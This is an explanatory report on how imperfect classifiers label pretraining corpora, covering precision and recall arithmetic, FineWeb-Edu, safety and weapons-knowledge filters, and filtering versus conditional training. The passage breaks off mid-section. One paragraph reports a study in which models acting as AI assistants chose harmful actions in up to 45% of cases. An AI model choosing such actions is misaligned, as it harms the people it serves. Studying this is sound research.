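# What happens when an imperfect classifier labels an entire pretraining corpus

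## What it means to label a pretraining corpus by machine

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text (the pretraining corpus) and gets better at predicting how each passage continues. Later stages train it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or turn down certain requests. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge, as the K2 Team (2026) explain in *K2-Horizon*, the documentation of six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

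The pieces of text are called tokens, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 250,000 tokens for most of the K2-Horizon models. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that really came next a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows. The K2 Team describe each token as a label for the context before it, so that a page containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many right ones.

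Pretraining teaches a model to imitate whatever the corpus contains, including abuse and nonsense. Developers therefore want a second kind of label, which judges whether a model should learn from a page at all. A mistake in this label matters more than an arithmetic error on a web page, because one label can admit or exclude a whole document.

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to label by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so one trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 5,700 years to read them. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, which puts the time between about 4,600 and 6,100 years. A trillion tokens is no longer a large corpus. The K2 Team trained four of their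 models on 22 trillion, which would take about 125,000 years to read by OpenAI's rule, although much of that corpus is code, mathematics or text in other languages, for which the conversion is rougher.

About 25,000 people hired to label text by hand could read a trillion tokens in a year, working eight hours a day for 250 days. They would have no time to think about what they read, and they would have to start again whenever the definition of bad text changed. Such changes are normal. In *Snorkel*, a paper on a system for producing training labels cheaply, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) report that class definitions shifted during projects at the laboratories and companies they worked with.

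### The labeller and its uses

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes. It learns from examples which features of a text go with which class, and it typically gives a new text a score for how likely the text is to belong to a given class. The labeller is the classifier that scores or labels every piece of a corpus.

A labeller has to run on the whole corpus, so it must use little compute. The usual choice for web text is fastText, a small and very fast classifier, according to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. A large language model would often judge better, but running it over trillions of tokens takes too much compute, so developers commonly use it only on a sample. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 128,000 documents and then trained a much smaller classifier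 on its answers. A large model used this way is called the teacher model. Lists of forbidden words take even less compute, but they match words without regard to context. Rathi and Radford point out that only the surrounding text shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.

The K2 Team used classifiers to label 7.751 billion web documents containing 6.754 trillion tokens, an average of about 870 tokens per document. Each document got a quality tier, one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Almost certainly, no one has looked at more than a tiny fraction of those labels.

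Developers can use the labels in three ways. They can remove the flagged text before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that removed sexual and similar content from the model's corpus and scrubbed personal data from it. Developers can also keep all the text and insert tags that record each label. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) extends this approach by interleaving safety tags and short reflections with the original passages. Or they can reweight the text so that each passage counts for more or less in training according to its score, as Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did in one arm of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*.

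### Counting the mistakes

In this report, unwanted text is text that the people setting the standard would not want the model to imitate or learn from. A labeller can make two kinds of error. It can mark unwanted text as acceptable, which leaves missed text (false negatives) in the corpus, or mark acceptable text as unwanted, which produces wrongly flagged text (false positives).

How often each happens depends partly on the threshold, the score above which the labeller's output counts as a flag. A person chooses it. Three shares then describe the result:

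- Prevalence is the share of the whole corpus that is unwanted.
- Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the labeller flags.
- Precision is the share of the flagged text that is in fact unwanted.

Suppose a corpus holds one trillion tokens, of which 1% are unwanted. The labeller has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable text. These invented figures give the following counts, in billions of tokens:

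| | Labeller flags it | Labeller passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwanted text** | 9 (correctly flagged) | 1 (missed) | 10 |
| **Acceptable text** | 19.8 (wrongly flagged) | 970.2 (correctly passed) | 990 |
| **Total** | 28.8 | 971.2 | 1,000 |

Precision is 9 divided by 28.8, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of what this labeller flags is perfectly acceptable, which tends to surprise people, since an error rate of 2% on acceptable text sounds small. The trouble is that there is 99 times as much acceptable text as unwanted text for the 2% to act on. As a formula:

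precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × share of acceptable text wrongly flagged)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. With the same labeller, it would be 83% if prevalence were 10%, and about 4% if prevalence were 0.1%. Precision therefore depends on both the labeller and the corpus, so a published figure for one mix of text does not apply to another. Rathi and Radford, for instance, trained and validated their token labeller on an even split of medical and other tokens. That is a sensible way to train a classifier, but on an even split the labeller in the table would have a precision of 98%.

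Plain accuracy is even less informative. The labeller in the table is right on 97.9% of the corpus, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

If the developers discard everything flagged, the unwanted share of the corpus falls from 1% to about 0.1%. They also lose 19.8 billion tokens of acceptable text, and a billion unwanted tokens remain. Reading the missed text alone would take one person between five and six years without a break, so nobody will find it by browsing the remaining corpus.

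Lowering the threshold makes the labeller flag more text, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually drops. Rathi and Radford by default used the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and tested lower thresholds separately. The right threshold depends on how the developers plan to use the flags and how much they mind wrongly flagged text and missed text.

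The counts also don't show which texts the labeller gets wrong. A label error is random if its probability depends only on the text's true class, so that every unwanted passage has the same one-in-ten chance of being missed. It is systematic if it can be predicted from the text itself, for example from its dialect, style or length. Either kind could produce the billion missed tokens in the table. Errors in real labels are unlikely to be purely random; Rathi and Radford call their token labels "noisy in systematic ways".

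### Weak supervision

Training on labels like these is called weak supervision. In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* calls supervision strong when every training example has its true label, and weak otherwise. In the sense that matters for pretraining corpora, weak supervision means training on what Ratner and colleagues call "cheaper sources of labels that are noisier or heuristic" instead of careful human labels, knowing that some of them are wrong.

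The term "weakly" labelled data goes back at least to the late 1990s, when researchers wanted to fill molecular-biology databases with facts from research abstracts but found correct labels expensive. One popular technique for producing weak labels, distant supervision, takes them from an existing database. If the database lists a chemical as a cause of a disease, the program might label every sentence that mentions both as a statement of that fact, though some of those sentences will say something else. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) notes that distant supervision relied on a single rule of this kind and treated the resulting labels as free of error. Later work, called data programming, combined the votes of several rules, which could disagree.

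Zhou divides weak supervision into three types. Supervision is incomplete when only a small part of the data is labelled, inexact when the labels are too coarse, and inaccurate when some labels are false. Inaccuracy is the main concern with a machine-labelled corpus, but Zhou notes that the types often occur together, as they do here. The teacher model judges only a sample, so the labeller learns from incomplete labels. A single label for a long document is inexact if one paragraph is vile and the other forty are fine.

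Results about label errors in classifiers, such as those from older work on weak supervision, are a good place to start, but they do not automatically transfer to language models. In *Snorkel*, noisy labels train a classifier to predict those same labels, so developers can compare its output with a small set of careful labels and see how much error got through. A language model outputs text, and the labels affect it only through the passages it learned from, the tags on them or the weight each one got.

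### Preference, quality and topic

So far, "unwanted" has meant unwanted by any standard. In practice, developers use labellers to detect at least three different things, and the differences affect how useful the available evidence is.

A preference label records whether people would want a model to write a given kind of text. The idea comes from Korbak and colleagues, whose examples of text that fails this test include falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code. A threatening letter belongs in a court record, where it may be useful to a historian, but it would still fail the test because few people want an assistant to write one.

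A quality label marks poor text. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, which runs the web archive that supplies many corpora, scored a sample of that archive with ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. He uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and he calls that "only a proxy" for how the finished model performs on benchmark tests. The prediction does not measure whether the page is true, kind or well written.

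A topic label marks text on a particular subject, usually because knowledge of that subject could be dangerous. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. A labeller for medicine should flag an excellent medical article just as readily as a bad one.

A text's quality and topic don't determine whether people would want a model to write it. A fluent, well-edited swindle may get a high quality score, while a kind but badly spelled forum reply gets a low one. A page that warns readers against making poison gas is on a hazardous topic, but most people would be happy for a model to write it.

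Much of the measured evidence on imperfect corpus labels concerns quality and topic, so applying it to preference labels is an inference. That inference may well be reasonable, since the training procedure is the same whatever the label means, but there is reason for caution. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text did not stop their models from learning to refuse medical questions, although earlier studies had found that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. They suggest that a model trained without medical text can still recognise medical words because they are unfamiliar, whereas a model trained without abusive text has seen the words used in abuse in innocent sentences, so they don't stand out. If that explanation is right, filtering out a subject and filtering out a manner of speaking have different effects on what a model can recognise, and errors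 in the two filters may do different damage.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to direct evidence on preference. It tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to find documents that discuss AI, or that mention intelligent machines and similar beings in a negative light, and it flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. They then compared two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on the unfiltered corpus and one on the filtered corpus. Each model had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in the role of an AI assistant. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. Removing text that a machine has flagged can therefore change how a model acts as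 well as what it knows. But the blocklist selected documents largely by subject, and Tice and colleagues did not vary its error rate. They describe the role of pretraining in shaping a model's dispositions as understudied.

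## How the labels are made and how many are wrong

Most developers who label a corpus with a trained classifier follow the same five steps. They write down a standard, have a teacher model apply it to a sample of pages, train a small labeller to reproduce the teacher's answers, score the whole corpus with that labeller, and use a threshold to turn the scores into decisions. Every step introduces some error, but the accuracy figures that developers publish usually measure only how well the labeller matches its teacher.

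### The written standard and the teacher

FineWeb-Edu is a useful example because its developers published so much about it. It is an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens of web text, selected for educational value from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents both. A rubric awards each page up to five points for educational value. A page earns one point for basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it. It earns a third point if it suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and a fifth only if it is "perfectly suited for teaching" at primary or grade school. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the same rubric to other languages, adding only a note of the language.

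The developers tied the rubric to school level to keep the teacher from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A sound review article on liver disease should therefore score low, and a very good short story probably should too. "Quality" is a much broader name for the score than the rubric supports.

A rubric for harmful text loses nuance in a different way, by giving the same score to different kinds of content. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and told the teacher to assign the highest score that applied. A score of 3 covers both prejudiced remarks about social groups and brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes, so a newspaper's two-line report of a burglary can get the same score as a racist joke. The teacher also gave a short reason for each score, but a labeller that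 learns only the number can't show this difference in its labels.

Even a perfectly applied standard may not match the developers' goal. Rathi and Radford point out that their labeller labels text by whether it contains medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. Some passages with no medical content improve a model's medical ability, and some medical passages hardly improve it.

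The teacher then applies the standard to a sample. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages. Its scores differ from the ones people would give. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that, on a deliberately difficult selection of pages, human annotators using the same rubric gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a later version of the model did.

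Language models can misapply a rubric in ways that are hard to anticipate and that a check for obvious confusions would miss. When Maini and colleagues tried several small models, the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One such page described a student's home-made robotic sunglasses and opened with a joke about the massive glowing ball in the sky. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3, for "illegal activity". Maini and colleagues used neither model for their final labels.

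The next step treats the teacher model's mistakes as correct answers. The FineWeb-Edu developers used Llama's scores as the ground truth when they tested their labeller, and Maini and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o-mini's scores. A labeller that reproduces the teacher's mistakes therefore gets a higher measured accuracy than one that corrects them.

### Why the labeller is small

The teacher could score the whole corpus, which would remove one source of error, but this would take too much compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token. Training the paper's model, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 3.14 × 10²² operations. By the same estimate, running a teacher with 70 billion parameters over those tokens once would take 7.7 × 10²², about two and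 a half times as many. The most compute-intensive version of the paper's filter would have added 0.83% to the training compute, including running the teacher on samples.

The gap is just as wide for FineWeb. The small labeller needed 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which are common in AI data centres, to score 15 trillion tokens. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured on the same type of chip, a teacher with 70 billion parameters would have needed roughly a million hours. Rathi and Radford judged it "prohibitively expensive" to run a model with 9 billion parameters over their corpus, and used a labeller with 224 million.

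This constraint depends on the size of the model being trained. Labelling the corpus takes the same amount of compute when the trained model gets larger, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. A developer training a very large model can therefore use a better labeller than an academic group can. The constraint also depends on the developers' priorities. Maini and colleagues ran a labeller with 7 billion parameters to train models with 1.7 billion.

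### How well the labeller copies its teacher

The FineWeb-Edu labeller runs each page through an existing embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers representing its content. A linear regression then converts those numbers into a score. The developers fitted the regression on 410,000 of Llama's scores and left the embedding model unchanged, so the labeller can only use distinctions that the embedding model already made. They rounded the score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

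They report an F1 score of 82% at that cut, which they describe as strong performance. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the page on which the company released the labeller, gives the full counts for 46,867 test pages. The teacher gave 4,339 of these pages a 3 or more. The labeller kept 2,679 of them and rejected the other 1,660. It also kept 834 pages that the teacher had scored lower. Its F1 is therefore 68% for the educational pages and 97% for the rest. The average of the two is about 83%, so the published figure is probably an average over both classes, which hides how much worse the labeller does on the rarer educational pages.

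The same counts show what would happen if the developers moved the labeller's cut while still trying to find the pages that the teacher had scored 3 or more:

| Labeller's cut | Share of test pages kept | Share of the teacher's choices kept | Share of kept pages that the teacher chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 31% | 98% | 29% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 62% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 1.0% | 11% | 98% |

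FineWeb-Edu selects pages to keep, which reverses the roles of the two errors. A strict cutoff discards good pages, and a lenient one lets in poor ones. Across the whole corpus, a cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens and a cutoff of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb.

Most of the disagreements are small. Of the 834 pages that the labeller wrongly kept, the teacher had given 764 a score of 2, one point below the cutoff. Hugging Face attributes most of the disagreement to noise in the teacher's scores, which is plausible for pages near the cutoff. Noise is a less convincing explanation at the top of the scale, where the labeller gave a 5 to only one of the 125 pages that the teacher had scored 5.

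The developers tried different thresholds and chose the one that best balanced scores on knowledge and reasoning tests against scores on other tests, rather than the one that agreed best with the teacher. A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of the selected text, scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for a model trained on unselected FineWeb. A labeller that rejects more than a third of the pages its teacher would have kept can therefore still be very useful, because the web is large enough that FineWeb-Edu could lose good pages and still have enough text.

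For their safety filter, Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible, so they gave every page two scores and used the higher one. One score came from Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model that applied the rubric directly. The other came from a much smaller embedding-based classifier with 137 million parameters. They report using 10,000 GPT-4 labels to train this classifier, but their appendix lists a larger training mixture of 30,000 ordinary web pages and 9,000 toxic texts. They added the toxic texts, a third of which came from the message board 4chan, because ordinary web pages contain too few unsafe examples to learn from.

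On held-out pages labelled by GPT-4o-mini, the recall of the different labellers was as follows:

| Labeller | Recall, counting scores of 1 or more as unsafe | Recall, counting scores of 3 or more as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| List of profanities | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety model | 10% | 26% |
| Small embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two scores | 95% | 75% |

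The combined labeller is good at detecting that something is at least slightly wrong with a page, but much worse at recognising serious harm. Both labellers gave scores below 3 to a quarter of the pages that the teacher scored 3 or more. Some of those pages still got a 1 or 2, so a developer who keeps only pages scoring 0 would remove them, but one who removes only pages scoring 3 or more would not. Because the combined labeller takes the higher score, a mistake by either labeller is enough to flag a harmless page. Maini and colleagues say that their combined labeller gives positive scores to too many pages whose true score is 0, which they accept because they prioritise recall.

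### Long pages and mixed pages

Small labellers can process only a limited amount of text at once. The sample code that Hugging Face publishes for the FineWeb-Edu labeller cuts each page off at the limit of its embedding model. Maini and colleagues list that limit as 512 tokens for a closely related version. The K2 Team's web documents averaged about 870 tokens, so such a labeller would process only the first three-fifths of a page of average length. Text past the cutoff, such as an abusive comment thread at the bottom of a long recipe page, cannot affect the label.

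The usual remedy is to divide a long page into pieces, score each one and give the page its highest score. Maini and colleagues did this with their embedding classifiers, and O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if any of its pieces exceeded the threshold. This covers the whole page, but it gives long pages more chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 2% of acceptable pieces and its errors on different pieces are independent. An acceptable page of one piece then has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, while an acceptable court judgment of 40 pieces has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Real errors within one document tend to occur together, which lowers that figure, but the method still systematically flags acceptable long texts more often than acceptable short ones.

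Neither method solves the problem of a page that really is mixed. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) labels each line separately, which makes it possible to remove a bad line and keep the page, but its classifier gets each line without the lines around it. Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens, using a model that does take the surrounding text into account.

### Two filters for dangerous knowledge

Two 2025 studies covered every step from the standard to a trained model. Both tried to keep a model from learning about weapons, so they used topic labels. Their reported error rates need careful interpretation.

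In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labelled documents to test a classifier on, so they generated some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons.

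Chen and colleagues compared six methods, from matching a list of dangerous names to asking a large model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written standard, had the best F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the smaller model.

The small model scored only two points below Sonnet on the synthetic test documents. Chen and colleagues also tested a two-step filter that added Sonnet's verdict to the small model's. Surprisingly, it slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, which it was meant to lower. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt. The two-point difference on synthetic documents was therefore a poor guide to which filter would work.

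Filtering with the small classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. It caused no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. The effect is real but modest, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they had meant to remove. This is evidence about the classifier's precision but not its recall, because the samples include none of the text it missed.

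O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on biology and published much more about their filter's errors. The first stage of the filter uses a list of 6,178 terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from research papers on sensitive topics, and flags any document containing at least two of them. The list includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly", so this stage flags a lot of ordinary biology and medicine. They could correct this with a second stage, in which a trained classifier examined the flagged documents and released the harmless ones.

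Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite O'Brien and colleagues for a classifier with "only 44% precision at 98% recall", which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The numbers are right, but they describe the keyword list, not the trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues applied the list alone to the main pretraining data of both their filtered models, and it removed 8.42% of the documents. They used the classifier for only one of the models, in a final phase of pretraining on 50 billion selected tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

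The 44% precision also depends heavily on the test documents. About 36% of them were on the sensitive topics. The rest included general biology papers and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged, which were the hardest acceptable documents to classify. The list flagged about 69% of those acceptable documents. On the web it flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so it must have flagged a much smaller share of the acceptable ones there. The share of acceptable text that a labeller wrongly flags therefore changes from one corpus to another, as precision does, because it depends on how closely the acceptable text resembles the unwanted kind.

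The sizes of the training sets allow a rough estimate of the list's precision on web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it classified only about 8,500 of them (11%) as being on the sensitive topics. If those pages were typical, the list removed about 35 million documents from the pretraining data, and about 31 million of them were not on those topics. O'Brien and colleagues do not report this estimate, and it relies on Llama's classifications, but 11% is probably closer than 44% to the filter's precision in use.

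Even so, the filter worked. On the WMDP biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2%. The model whose data was filtered by the keyword list throughout scored 34.7%, and the one that used the classifier in the final phase scored 33.9%. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the sensitive text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, but warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks do not detect.

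Such a crude filter probably did so little damage because it removed only about 35 million of 410 million documents, which left plenty of other text to train on. The result might not extend to preference labels. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

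### What laboratories disclose about current models

Developers of the leading models of 2026 confirm that they filter pretraining data but disclose very little about how well the filtering works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". These descriptions are too general to calculate precision or recall from.

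Older documents were sometimes more specific about the targets. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it used its moderation system and safety classifiers to filter out hateful content, violence and weapons-related information, among other things. It added that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", and that most of its effective safety work came after pretraining. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the large developers' statements about filtering for harmful content and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how well it worked. Error rates therefore come mainly from open studies, which used much smaller models.

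### The errors in a trillion tokens

The invented labeller from the earlier example, which catches 90% of unwanted text and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable text, is about as good as the real ones. On an even mix of unwanted and acceptable text, its F1 score would be 0.94. Chen and colleagues' small classifier had the same F1 on its synthetic documents, as did Rathi and Radford's document labeller on its test pages. On a corpus in which only 1% of the text is unwanted, the F1 of the same invented labeller would fall to 0.46.

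In the trillion-token example, this labeller missed a billion unwanted tokens. A test against the teacher's labels could leave out about half of them. Suppose the teacher recognises 95% of unwanted text, and the labeller flags 95% of what the teacher recognises and nothing that the teacher passes. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The teacher missed roughly half of the billion tokens, and the labeller alone missed the rest. The developers' test would show a recall of 95%, because it treats text that the teacher passed as acceptable.

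The effect of prevalence is easier to follow with odds than with percentages:

correctly flagged ÷ wrongly flagged = (unwanted text ÷ acceptable text) × (recall ÷ share of acceptable text wrongly flagged)

The last factor belongs to the labeller, at least for a given kind of acceptable text. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a passage is unwanted by 45, whatever the odds were before. When unwanted text is rare, 45 is not very much:

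| Prevalence | Precision | Acceptable tokens flagged for each unwanted token caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 222 |

Text about making weapons presumably belongs near the bottom of this table, and mild rudeness near the top. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a labeller with 90% recall can wrongly flag at most about 0.009% of acceptable text, or one token in 11,000, if half of its flags are to be right. None of the labellers described above comes with evidence of an error rate that low on acceptable text from ordinary web pages.

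Developers can also move the threshold. What they gain depends on how far the scores of unwanted and acceptable text overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold gives the figures above, the results for a trillion tokens are these:

| Recall | Unwanted tokens missed (billions) | Acceptable tokens flagged (billions) | Precision | Unwanted share of what is kept |
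|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 86% | 0.41% |
| 78% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 61% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 19.8 | 31% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 99.0 | 9% | 0.02% |

With each further reduction in missed text, the labeller flags more acceptable tokens for every additional unwanted token it catches. The ratio is about 12 to 1 between the second and third rows, and about 190 to 1 between the last two. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and a labeller may score some unwanted text so low that no practical threshold would catch it. A developer with more text than it needs, like O'Brien and colleagues, can choose a row far down this table if it discards the flagged text. A developer who keeps the flagged text and trains on it with a tag loses none of those 99 billion acceptable tokens, but trains on all of them with the wrong tag.

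## What a wrong label does under each training objective

A label affects a language model only through the training objective, the quantity the model is trained to maximise. Filtering, tagging and reweighting use the label differently, so the same mistake can do different damage under each. Filtering and tagging are more similar than they seem, because both train the model towards the same distribution of text.

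### The text that the model learns to reproduce

Let p(x) be the chance that a passage drawn at random from the corpus is x, and let g(x) be the chance that the labeller passes x. Here x can be a single passage or a whole kind of text, such as insults. The average of g over the corpus, written E[g], is the share of the corpus that passes. For the invented labeller in the trillion-token example, that share is 97.12%.

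Suppose the developers delete everything that the labeller flags. A random draw from the original corpus has a chance of p(x) × g(x) of being x and passing. Only a share E[g] of the corpus survives, so dividing by E[g] gives the distribution of the filtered corpus:

q(x) = p(x) × g(x) ÷ E[g]

In conditional training, the developers delete nothing. They put a "good" tag in front of text that passes and a "bad" tag in front of the rest, and they start the finished model off with the "good" tag. What matters is then p(x | good), the distribution of text that follows that tag. By Bayes' rule,

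p(x | good) = p(x) × p(good | x) ÷ p(good)

The chance that x has the "good" tag is g(x), and the share of the corpus with that tag is E[g], so this is q(x) again. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), likewise describes conditional training as approximating the distribution of internet text conditioned on the scorer's label.

Pretraining pushes the model towards q because it maximises the average log-probability that the model gives to text drawn from q. That average equals the negative entropy of q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's distribution. The model can change only the divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. A model that fits its data perfectly produces each kind of text in proportion to p(x) × g(x), so it reproduces whatever the labeller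 passes, whether or not people would want it.

### Equal recall, different models

The formula multiplies each kind of text's share of the corpus by g ÷ E[g], its pass rate divided by the average pass rate. In the trillion-token example, 1% of the corpus is unwanted and the labeller misses a tenth of that. If the misses are random, every kind of unwanted text has a pass rate of 0.1, so insults, scams and threats all have their shares multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.9712, or about 0.103, which makes them about ten times rarer.

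Now suppose that the labeller catches all the unwanted text except one kind, threats worded as friendly advice, which makes up 0.1% of the corpus and always passes. The formula multiplies its share by 1 ÷ 0.9712, so it rises slightly:

| | Before filtering | After, if misses are random | After, if all misses are veiled threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Veiled threats** | 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.103% |
| **All other unwanted text** | 0.9% | 0.093% | 0% |
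| **Total** | 1% | 0.103% | 0.103% |

Recall is 90% in both cases. A developer who knows only the recall and the total cannot tell whether the model will hardly ever produce veiled threats or will produce them as often as a model trained on everything.

The same arithmetic applies to wrongly flagged text. If the labeller wrongly flags 2% of acceptable text at random, every kind of acceptable text loses about 2% of its volume, which hardly matters. If the same number of errors all fall on one dialect that makes up 1.98% of the corpus, the corpus loses the whole dialect, even though the labeller's precision is the same in both cases.

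Strict filters make blind spots worse, because the formula divides by the share of the corpus that passes. If a labeller passes only 10% of the corpus, text that always passes becomes ten times as common, so the veiled threats grow from 0.1% to 1%. Even if the filter removed all other unwanted text, the filtered corpus would still be 1% unwanted, the same share as before filtering.

Filters this strict are in use. FineWeb-Edu kept 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens, so any kind of text that always passed its labeller is more than 11 times as common in FineWeb-Edu as in FineWeb. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes three filters that used toxicity scores from a service called Perspective API to keep 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents in C4, a large corpus of web pages. If veiled threats made up 0.1% of the corpus and always passed, their share would rise to 0.12%, 0.18% and 0.45%.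 Filtering increases the share of missed text but not the amount. However, if developers repeat the surviving text to fill a fixed training budget, the model also processes the missed text more times.

The formula also applies in the middle of a text, if p(x) stands for the chance of each continuation given the text so far. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of an unwanted continuation under the "good" tag = odds without the tag × (share of unwanted text missed ÷ share of acceptable text passed)

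For the invented labeller, the last factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.1. After a neutral opening, where 1% of continuations would otherwise be unwanted, the tag reduces the share to 0.1%. After a hostile prompt, where 90% would otherwise be unwanted, the tag reduces it only to 48%. These figures assume the labeller is equally accurate in both settings, but they suggest that a tag learned from an imperfect labeller is least effective against users who are determined to get around it.

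### Five objectives and their errors

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use a score, R(x), where higher is better. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide.

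The labellers for these tasks differ greatly in how error-prone they are. The toxicity score was the negative of the probability of toxicity given by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. For personal information, the labeller combined fixed patterns with a trained name detector. For Python style, an automatic checker counted violations of the style guide, so its output is very close to the standard itself. Korbak and colleagues did not vary the error rates, so the following account of the effects of errors is based on the form of each objective.

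Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. It uses no labels, and all text counts equally.

Filtering maximises log π(x) only for documents whose average sentence score passes a threshold. The model therefore trains at full weight on undesirable text that the classifier missed, and loses any knowledge contained in text that was wrongly flagged. To keep the training budget fixed, Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents, including the missed text. Their toxicity threshold was very strict, with a maximum average score of 0.00078. One sentence scoring 0.9 is enough to remove a thousand-sentence document in which every other sentence scores zero, so a single false alarm can remove a long and useful text.

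Conditional training puts a tag, c, before each sentence or line of code and maximises the probability of the whole tagged document:

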